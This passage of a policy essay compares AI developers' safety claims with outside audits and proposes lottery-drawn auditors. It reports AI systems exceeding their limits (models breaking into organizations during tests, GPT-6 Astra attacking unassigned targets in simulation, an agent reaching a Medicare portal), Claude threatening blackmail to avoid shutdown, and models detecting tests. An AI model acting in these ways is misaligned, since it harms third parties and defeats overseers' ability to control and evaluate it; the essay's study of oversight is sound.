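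INPO also had a regulator behind it. For years INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and its owner did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's complaints to the utility's board had much effect only after the shutdown, and the company's top executives soon left.

American reactors ran at less than 60% of their capacity in 1980 and at about 90% from the early 2000s, which suggests much better operation. INPO, the regulator, new owners and experience all contributed, but nobody can say how much each one did. INPO and the regulator also both missed severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

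In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association required its members to join a program called Responsible Care, which had codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members with other chemical companies in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Dirtier companies were more likely to belong, and after the program began, members cut their emissions more slowly than non-members did. The association had no outside inspections at the time and did not expel members who ignored the codes, so a company could benefit from the program's reputation without following them.

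Responsible Care did better at preventing accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that it cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about 69%, although in a companion study they found that it raised the plants' toxic air pollution by about 16%. Both studies are statistical comparisons of companies that chose whether to join, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But the contrast is plausible, because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while neighbors breathe most of the pollution. The program may have worked where companies already had a good reason to comply.

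### Which of these conditions hold for AI

An auditor that specialized in frontier models would have perhaps half a dozen clients, much closer to DeAngelo's auditor with 4 clients than to the one with 200. Refusing fees would only partly remove its dependence on each client. An evaluator funded by donations still needs developers to give it access to their models, and it may hesitate to publish something that would stop them from inviting it back.

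Developers also hold most of the evidence. Outsiders know about the break-ins by Anthropic's models because Anthropic reported them. A developer can run a hundred tests of a model and describe only sixty in the system card, much as drug companies once published only some of their trials. AI has no equivalent of a trial registry to show which forty are missing, and no regulator that holds the full set of results, as the FDA does for drugs.

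The lack of a standard may be the hardest of these problems to fix. Gujarat's inspectors could check whether smoke contained more than 150 milligrams of particles per cubic meter. Nobody has written down a comparable limit for how readily a model may deceive its users, so a developer's safety team, or an auditor working closely with it, has to interpret ambiguous results. When the evidence was ambiguous, people in the laboratory experiments favored their own side without meaning to, even when they earned money for being accurate. A rule such as "nothing leaves this network" allows much less room for this bias, so audits of containment should be more trustworthy than audits of alignment.

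The shortage of AI experts resembles the FAA's shortage of aviation experts. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for, or own shares in, the companies that make them. A regulator that relied on these people would face the same conflict of interest the FAA faced when it relied on Boeing employees to help certify Boeing's planes.

AI companies have only part of what made INPO work. The Hugging Face breach damaged trust in the whole industry, and several chief executives now talk as though a safety failure at one company would hurt them all. But they compete for the same customers, which the utilities did not, and any safety technique they share could also help a rival. No American agency has clear authority to stop a model that fails a safety test, the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down Peach Bottom. Without that threat, a program run by the developers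 could easily fail as Responsible Care did.

But rechecking should be easier for AI than it was in Gujarat. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, so the colleges had to send people out soon after the auditor's visit, and even an honest auditor's reading could differ from theirs. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second team can run the same test a month later for little more than the cost of computing. The second team would still need the developer's permission, and if the model can detect that it is being tested, it will probably do so again when the test is repeated.

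## How AI developers' safety claims fare when outsiders check them

Outside teams have already rerun some of the developers' tests and checked some of their promises, so it is possible to ask whether the companies' mistakes lean toward their sales. A developer gains by overstating what its model can do for customers. It also gains by understating the danger, because a model that looks safe needs fewer restrictions. The two can pull against each other, since skill at hacking or laboratory work is a selling point in an announcement and a risk in a system card. (A laboratory that really did sell by frightening people, as Huang suspects, would overstate both.)

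### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments on AI that the Biden administration had negotiated. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. A company earned a point on a question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

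The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The individual questions are more revealing than the ranking. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which doubles as advertising, but OpenAI got no point for reporting limitations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for giving the government information that wasn't public. The worst results concerned the protection of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run it. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, including Nvidia and Meta. (Nvidia mainly sells chips, and Meta was giving its weights away, so a zero means less for them.)

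A sales motive would produce roughly this pattern, but companies also have a good reason not to publish details about their security, since those details help thieves. A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof, so a company that kept a promise without publishing proof scored the same as one that broke it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, collected evidence on companies' practices up to June 3 for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The evidence covered 37 indicators, from test results to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts used it to judge whether the practices were good enough, and gave grades from A to F in six areas.

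| Company | White House commitments met, on public evidence | Safety Index grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Google | 77% | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | not graded |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | did not sign | F |

The two rankings nearly agree, but the grades are much harsher because a company can do what it promised and still do too little. The reviewers found that almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Some outside testers took money from the developers whose models they tested, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people do something dangerous. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. The timing matters a good deal because accidents over the summer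 had happened before release.

The index has weaknesses. The institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. The experts chose their own weights. Two indicators reward companies for filling in the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that the institute organized. Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, co-founded the institute. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and Anthropic also did well in the White House study, so I would not make too much of that connection.

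### Whether system cards support their conclusions

A system card usually concludes that a model is safe enough to release, and several reviewers have asked whether the tests in it justify that conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a checklist for reporting tests related to chemical and biological weapons. Seven of the checklist's 23 applicable items appeared in none of the reports, including a statement of what result would have proved the conclusion wrong.

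Google's report compared Gemini's scores on six tests with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed only that the new model was somewhat better. When Reed and his co-authors added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had answered a harder version of one test. A reader could reasonably draw a more worrying conclusion from the comparison with experts.

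Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reached a similar verdict on the same generation of models. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI did not explain why it still considered the model's abilities short of dangerous. Within months, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all changed their position to say that their best models might have dangerous biological skills and that safeguards would prevent misuse. Some of these models were newer, so the change doesn't prove that the earlier claims were false, but it suggests that the earlier models were not far short of dangerous.

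Safety claims are often poorly supported in other public documentation too. Mahule examined 412 claims in *From Claims to Compliance*, drawn from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project, and rated only 26% of the safety claims as well supported. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the field demands less evidence for safety claims than for ordinary benchmark results, when it should demand more. Researchers can usually rerun a benchmark, but they often get only a few paragraphs of prose to support a claim that a model poses no catastrophic risk.

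### Trying harder on some tests than on others

A model's score depends heavily on *elicitation*, meaning how hard the testers try to get its best performance. They can give it better tools, more computing time or more attempts. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then about 0.72 after recalculating the result to allow several attempts.

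A company that wants to impress customers will elicit as much as it can. On a test for danger, it has less reason to bother. The cases below fit that suspicion:

| Test | What a high score suggests | Developer's result | Outsiders' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, OpenAI's o3 | Skill | over 25% | about 10% |
| AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | Danger | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| A set of Meta's hacking tests | Danger | 5% | 100% |
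| Virology test, o3's gain over o1 | Danger | none | 9 points |

The mathematics result came from Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath. Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, using less computing power and a somewhat different set of problems than OpenAI had, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI made anything up. For the virology test, OpenAI used an easier multiple-choice version, on which o3 and o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later used a harder version, on which o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

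*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites broader evidence that outside testers often get substantially lower scores than developers report. Stein-Perlman's examples of tests for dangerous capabilities may be less representative, since he says he picked them because they were bad. Weak elicitation of a model's capabilities may also have an innocent explanation, since safety teams often have little time before a release, but whatever the cause, it makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

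### Capability gains presented as safety gains

A company can also mislead people with an accurate score. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmark results with general ability across dozens of models. Many safety scores rose with general ability and with the computing used in training. A developer could therefore build a bigger model and announce its higher safety score as progress on safety without having done any safety work, a practice Ren and colleagues called *safetywashing*.

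Suppose a truthfulness score usually rises by 2 points for each 1-point gain in general ability. A new model gains 10 points in ability and 23 in truthfulness. The company can honestly advertise the 23-point gain, but 20 of those points would be expected from the gain in ability, and only 3 need another explanation.

The 20 points still have some value, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer for many purposes. But greater ability also makes a model better at hacking and deception, which such a benchmark doesn't measure. People now use the word more loosely. One Safety Index reviewer applied it to companies that market a model as safer than its rivals when the models differ only marginally on the largest risks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers may present complete paperwork as proof of rigorous testing.

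### METR and the British institute on models from 2026

METR has since reviewed some of Anthropic's arguments with access to material the public can't see. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no," which made the result look slightly more reassuring.

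METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of any reported case of full automation supported it. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of Anthropic's planned corrections and still found the support inadequate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable. It assessed a separate report about whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and found the evidence generally clearly represented.

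Outsiders are also running out of tests that are hard enough. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable beyond that. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, independent research confirmed that Mythos had raised the threat from hacking, but not by how much. Anthropic's warning was therefore at least partly right. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Mythos, but key parts of Anthropic's risk report remained redacted and no outsider could reproduce the main safety results.

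AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's filters against hacking requests switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software they depended on. That was more than four times the rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 6.3% of runs. The finding doesn't contradict OpenAI, which had already given Astra its highest rating for hacking ability, but that rating doesn't measure whether the model will use the ability unasked.

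Some errors have exaggerated the risk. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 AISI criticized many studies of whether models scheme against their developers for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and drawing exaggerated conclusions. In Anthropic's best-known example, Claude threatened to reveal a fictional man's affair to avoid being shut down. Most press coverage did not emphasize that the researchers had deliberately closed off the model's other options.

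In August 2025, rivals OpenAI and Anthropic also published tests of each other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, a result that hardly helps Anthropic sell its models. Anthropic also found some worrying behavior in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But each company knew the other was about to publish results on its models, which may have led both to soften their criticism.

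### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic already treats several of its newest models as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Its next threshold, CB-2, is whether a model could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a *new* weapon. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not, but nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed this judgement, which is one of its most important about these models.

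*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside reading of the published evidence, agrees that the determination is probably right but finds the evidence for it narrow. Much of that evidence consists of the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, the human participants had an estimated two to ten times the model's resources, which could make the model look weaker than it is. Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine other risks, such as autonomy, but has disclosed no such review for chemical and biological risks.

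Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report, but had not done so at the time of writing.

Independent experts also disagree about what such tests should measure. Developers have often been reassured by the idea that making weapons requires *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people acquire in a laboratory and not from text. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) doubt this. They describe a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and argue that assessments built on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Making an explosive is different from making a virus, so the example doesn't settle the matter, but an outside review that shared Anthropic's assumption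 would add little.

### How long bad news took to come out

Accidents offer another check on candor, because a company that publishes good results at once may take its time over bad ones.

| Event | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons filters did not cover its contractors' chats | May 2025 to April 2026 | August 2026 |
| Claude models broke into three organizations | from April 2026 | July 30 |
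| Gemini broke into three companies | May 2026 | September 18 |
| An agent gained access to a Medicare portal | June 2026 | September 10, when the government was told |

In the first case, about 50,000 people who rated Claude's answers had access to models without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the earliest test in the second case to April.

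These delays range from about ten weeks to more than a year, counting from the day the filters should have been on. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed first, and OpenAI took about a week to admit responsibility. Google confirmed the Gemini intrusions only after a newspaper asked. So companies were quickest to disclose when someone else already knew, which fits the suspicion that they are reluctant to volunteer bad news.

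But part of each delay may have passed before the company knew about the incident. Anthropic found its break-ins only when it reviewed old test runs. Finding an incident late is less dishonest than announcing it late, but it is no more reassuring, and a company that never searches its records won't find such incidents to disclose. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it defines the term so narrowly that a break-in that injures nobody may not count.

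### Admissions that cost something

Developers have also published statements that a simple sales motive doesn't explain. On September 1, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the top level of its own scale, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. Roughly, this means a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, so it lost some business because of the rating. But it began rolling out a restricted version two days later, and the rating may also have made the model more appealing to some customers by suggesting that it was highly capable.

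Anthropic's admissions are harder to read as advertising. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the company found its Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models knowingly giving small amounts of help toward chemical weapons in some tests. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low." In September, it published cases in which scientists had used its models for work on biological weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. It also disclosed that a safety filter had been missing for 11 months, which is unlikely to attract customers. These admissions are good evidence that Anthropic doesn't suppress everything unwelcome, but they can't show how much it has left out.

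### Safety research inside the companies

Much of what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from the developers' own researchers, though how much depends on what counts as safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five large AI companies and six leading American universities. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI, 1,178 were on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and did less research on problems that appear in use, such as bias. The comparison leaves out most universities, so it doesn't measure the companies' share of the whole field.

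Some former employees say that their companies discouraged unwelcome findings. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left in 2024 partly because he found the limits on what he could publish too restrictive, though he thought some limits were reasonable. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in 2025. Wired reported that he had told colleagues his team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. OpenAI denied holding research back. Both men described pressure on what gets published, and neither claimed that OpenAI had falsified a safety test.

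### Who pays the evaluators and what they may publish

METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations and relies mainly on donations, although it has accepted free access to models. Other evaluators do take payment. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to examine it from the inside, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, so an unwelcome report could put more than Accenture's evaluation fee at risk. A group of evaluators has objected to this kind of arrangement in an open letter.

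Readers of AI evaluations often can't tell whether the evaluators have conflicts of interest. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out this information and how much access the evaluators had. In one well-known case, OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this, and the public learned of it only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score.

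Control over testing and publication matters as well as payment. Developers largely decide what outsiders test and what becomes public, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control." But as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

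On November 16, OpenAI signed its first agreements to embed outside evaluators, with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Under Apollo's terms, the most detailed he quotes, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

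Under that last condition, much depends on what employees are willing to tell outsiders. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and an assessor cannot ask OpenAI to confirm something that employees are too afraid to mention.

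## The case for outside judges, and who would pay them

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three employees OpenAI dismissed, wrote to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that safety staff rely on outside experts and that employees could no longer tell what conduct might get them dismissed. They were defending an arrangement in which OpenAI decides with advice from outsiders, while others want someone other than OpenAI to decide.

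### Taking the decision away from developers

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and 23 other researchers proposed requiring developers to show that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. For exceptionally capable systems, they wanted governments to be ready to license development and to halt it if a system showed worrying abilities.

Such a rule would reverse the burden of proof, which existing law puts on anyone who wants to stop a release. If the company has to show that the model is safe, it gains nothing by keeping the evidence to itself. But an honest developer may not be able to prove safety with today's tests, so the rule could amount to a ban on the strongest models. (That might not trouble Bengio or Hinton, who both signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.)

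Some legislators want similar powers. In September 2025 the American senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Energy Department test advanced AI systems. A developer that released one without taking part in the tests would pay at least $1 million a day. Anthropic now takes in that much about every eight minutes. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...* (September 2026). A week earlier, the government's update on AI had listed no bill on frontier models.

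Huang, Amodei and Altman all accept outside checks too. They and their critics disagree about who chooses the checker, who pays, what the checker may see, who controls publication, and whether anyone can stop a release. The main schemes differ on all five points:

| Scheme | Who chooses | Who pays | What the checker sees | Who controls publication | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
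| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic, for Accenture | Much what an employee sees, details unsettled | The evaluator, but Anthropic approves reports by new firms | None |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI covers computing; Transluce takes no fee | What OpenAI grants for each project | The assessor, subject to redactions | None |
| White House accord | Each company | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; reports go to a board committee | None |
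| California SB 813 | The developer, from state-approved bodies | The developer | What certification requires | Mainly the approved body | None, but it can refuse certification |
| European Commission | The Commission | The EU | Documents, the model and its source code | The Commission, under confidentiality rules | Yes, within the EU |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Taxpayers | What developers agree to share | The institute, within its agreements | None |

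### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on September 18. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and speak to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

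Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but in the long term it wants the money to "come from pooled or government sources," as AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces that idea to a policy framework the company published in June. The partnership isn't exclusive, so Accenture could also evaluate Anthropic's rivals.

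On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Hinton, published minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. They wrote that frontier developers should not own or govern evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that evaluators should accept no reward that depends on their findings. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic seems to conflict with the condition on other business.

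The letter does not forbid developers to pay their auditors, so developers could still look for a lenient one, as Gujarat's factories did. A renewed contract might count as a reward under the letter's terms, but it would be hard to prove why a developer had not renewed one.

OpenAI agreed separate terms with each of its four assessors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the research group Transluce, is unusually clear about the group's terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior. OpenAI approves each person on the team and decides on every request for more access. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. If OpenAI had not yet released the models in July's accident, this restriction would have kept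 the results of a similar assessment of them from the public.

Transluce's complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers will have some idea how far to trust the report. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

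The other pilots have different limits. METR had proposed a broad survey but will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, adds that none of them gets access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for this work exist yet.

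Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says these terms are incompatible with an independent investigation. (Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The terms certainly rule out final judgement by an outsider, but the assessors don't claim to offer that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for evidence on four specific questions, such as whether training gives models a reason to subvert their controls. OpenAI would still decide what to do with an unwelcome answer.

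### What governments can do now

On September 29, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

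The accord names no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to work out standards among themselves, so a developer could satisfy the text by hiring a friendly consultant for a week. The wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) allows that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws." For now, the accord's main visible effect is at OpenAI, which counts its November pilots toward its promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control." A court will therefore probably examine some of the evidence, whether or not OpenAI agrees.

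State legislators have tried to build a market for auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic backed two California bills meant to do this. Under SB 813, the state approves private organizations, which then certify developers that volunteer. Its first version, from 2025, also gave certified developers a defense against some injury suits, which would have weakened the liability that Huang relies on. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with a state agency and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Both bills let developers pick the auditor they prefer. Illinois' SB 315 is stricter and requires the largest developers to get outside audits.

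The European Commission has the strongest powers of any body in the table. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a developer to restrict or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone is about $1 billion. But the act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission might have had trouble acting on an accident like OpenAI's in July.

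Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release and can find things their developers didn't report, as it did when it found that GPT-6 Astra launched attacks in simulation that nobody had requested. But the institute has no legal right to see a model, and it cannot stop a release whatever it finds.

### Auditors drawn by lot

Nobody has yet combined Europe's legal powers with Britain's technical practice and a source of money that developers don't control. The system that made Gujarat's auditors more honest suggests how someone might do it:

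1. A law requires frontier developers to pay into a common fund and to admit whichever auditor the fund sends.
2. The fund keeps a list of qualified teams without conflicts of interest. It draws one for each developer every year and pays a flat fee that covers the work.
3. The team tests models that the developer uses internally as well as those it plans to sell. The developer keeps an exact copy of every model tested.
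4. A second team, also drawn by lot, repeats a random fifth of the tests and adds some of its own.
5. Teams whose results hold up earn a bonus. Both teams report to a regulator that can stop a release, and the public gets everything except genuine secrets.

Suppose each audit occupies 30 specialists for a year at $500,000 each and uses $5 million of computing, for a total of $20 million. If a recheck costs a fifth as much, one audit and one recheck a year for each of six developers would cost $144 million. Anthropic and OpenAI together bring in revenue at a rate of about $108 billion a year, so funding the whole system themselves would take about 0.13% of it. The $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest over five years is nearly three times what the system would cost over that period. These costs are guesses, but the scheme would still be affordable if they were ten times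 higher.

The small number of companies is a bigger problem than the money. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so the researchers could detect lenient auditors by comparing averages. With six developers, a random fifth of the audits is only about one a year, so the second team would have to recheck part of every audit instead. If the second team repeats 40 of an audit's 200 tests, an auditor who falsified ten results has a 90% chance of having at least one rechecked, but an auditor who falsified only one has an 80% chance of avoiding a recheck of that result. The fund should therefore have the few most important tests rechecked every time and choose from the rest by lottery.

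The bonus also has to allow for luck. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, two honest teams with 1,000 runs each might easily find different numbers of cases, such as 7 and 13. If one team reported 2 cases and a recheck found 15, the gap would be much harder to explain by chance.

A lottery also requires several teams that can do the same job, and OpenAI's four assessors each do a different one. The laboratories' worries about secrets make the shortage worse. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Six developers would then need at least six teams, not counting rechecks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already provides for cooling-off periods, which protect secrets but reduce the number of evaluators available.

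The rechecks in Gujarat were also unannounced. Inspectors can't easily surprise a developer when they work on its premises and use its computers, as Transluce's staff will. Under another measure Reuters describes, laboratory employees would watch the evaluators at work. The developer could then learn which tests are coming and train its next model to pass them. The second team would therefore need a sealed room, its own machines and the right to arrive unannounced.

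Part of this system already exists in accounting. After Enron, Congress created a board, the PCAOB, to inspect audit firms. Listed companies fund it roughly in proportion to their market value, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those whose governments blocked inspections. The auditors open to inspection reported more problems at their clients. So rechecks seem to help even when the client picks the auditor, and AI regulators could start with rechecks while they wait for enough teams to hold a lottery.

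### Proposals for frontier audits

The most detailed proposal of 2026 is *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI adviser. It would leave most of the work to private auditors, both businesses and nonprofits, because governments may lack the expertise and speed to do everything themselves. The auditors would get deep, secure access to information that developers don't publish, and would verify companies' claims and judge their practices against standards.

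It also defines four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. A shared scale would help readers because the word "independent" is now used for both a six-week visit and a permanent inspectorate. OpenAI's pilots belong near the bottom of the scale. But the scale doesn't determine who hires the auditor, and if developers do, they may compete to buy the cheapest audit that earns the level they want.

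In October, METR published its own proposal, under which evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions, Mother Jones reports. The AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard, AEF-1, for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will report how its conditions at OpenAI compare with that standard. Such reporting requires little from a developer and would let outsiders compare different laboratories' terms.

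### Do outsiders know enough?

Outside evaluators admit that their tests can prove little. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results may reveal little beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that tests become less accurate as systems grow more complex, particularly when several agents interact.

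The Hugging Face investigation shows the difficulty. OpenAI first offered METR and Redwood two days on its premises. Three researchers eventually got six days there, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

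All of this is a reason to give outside judges better access and more staff rather than leave the judgement to developers, whose own testers depend on the same immature science. Developers do know their models better, but requiring them to hand over transcripts and saved copies would remove some of that advantage. Computing power is less of an obstacle because an auditor has to run a model, not train one, and OpenAI is already covering the computing for Transluce.

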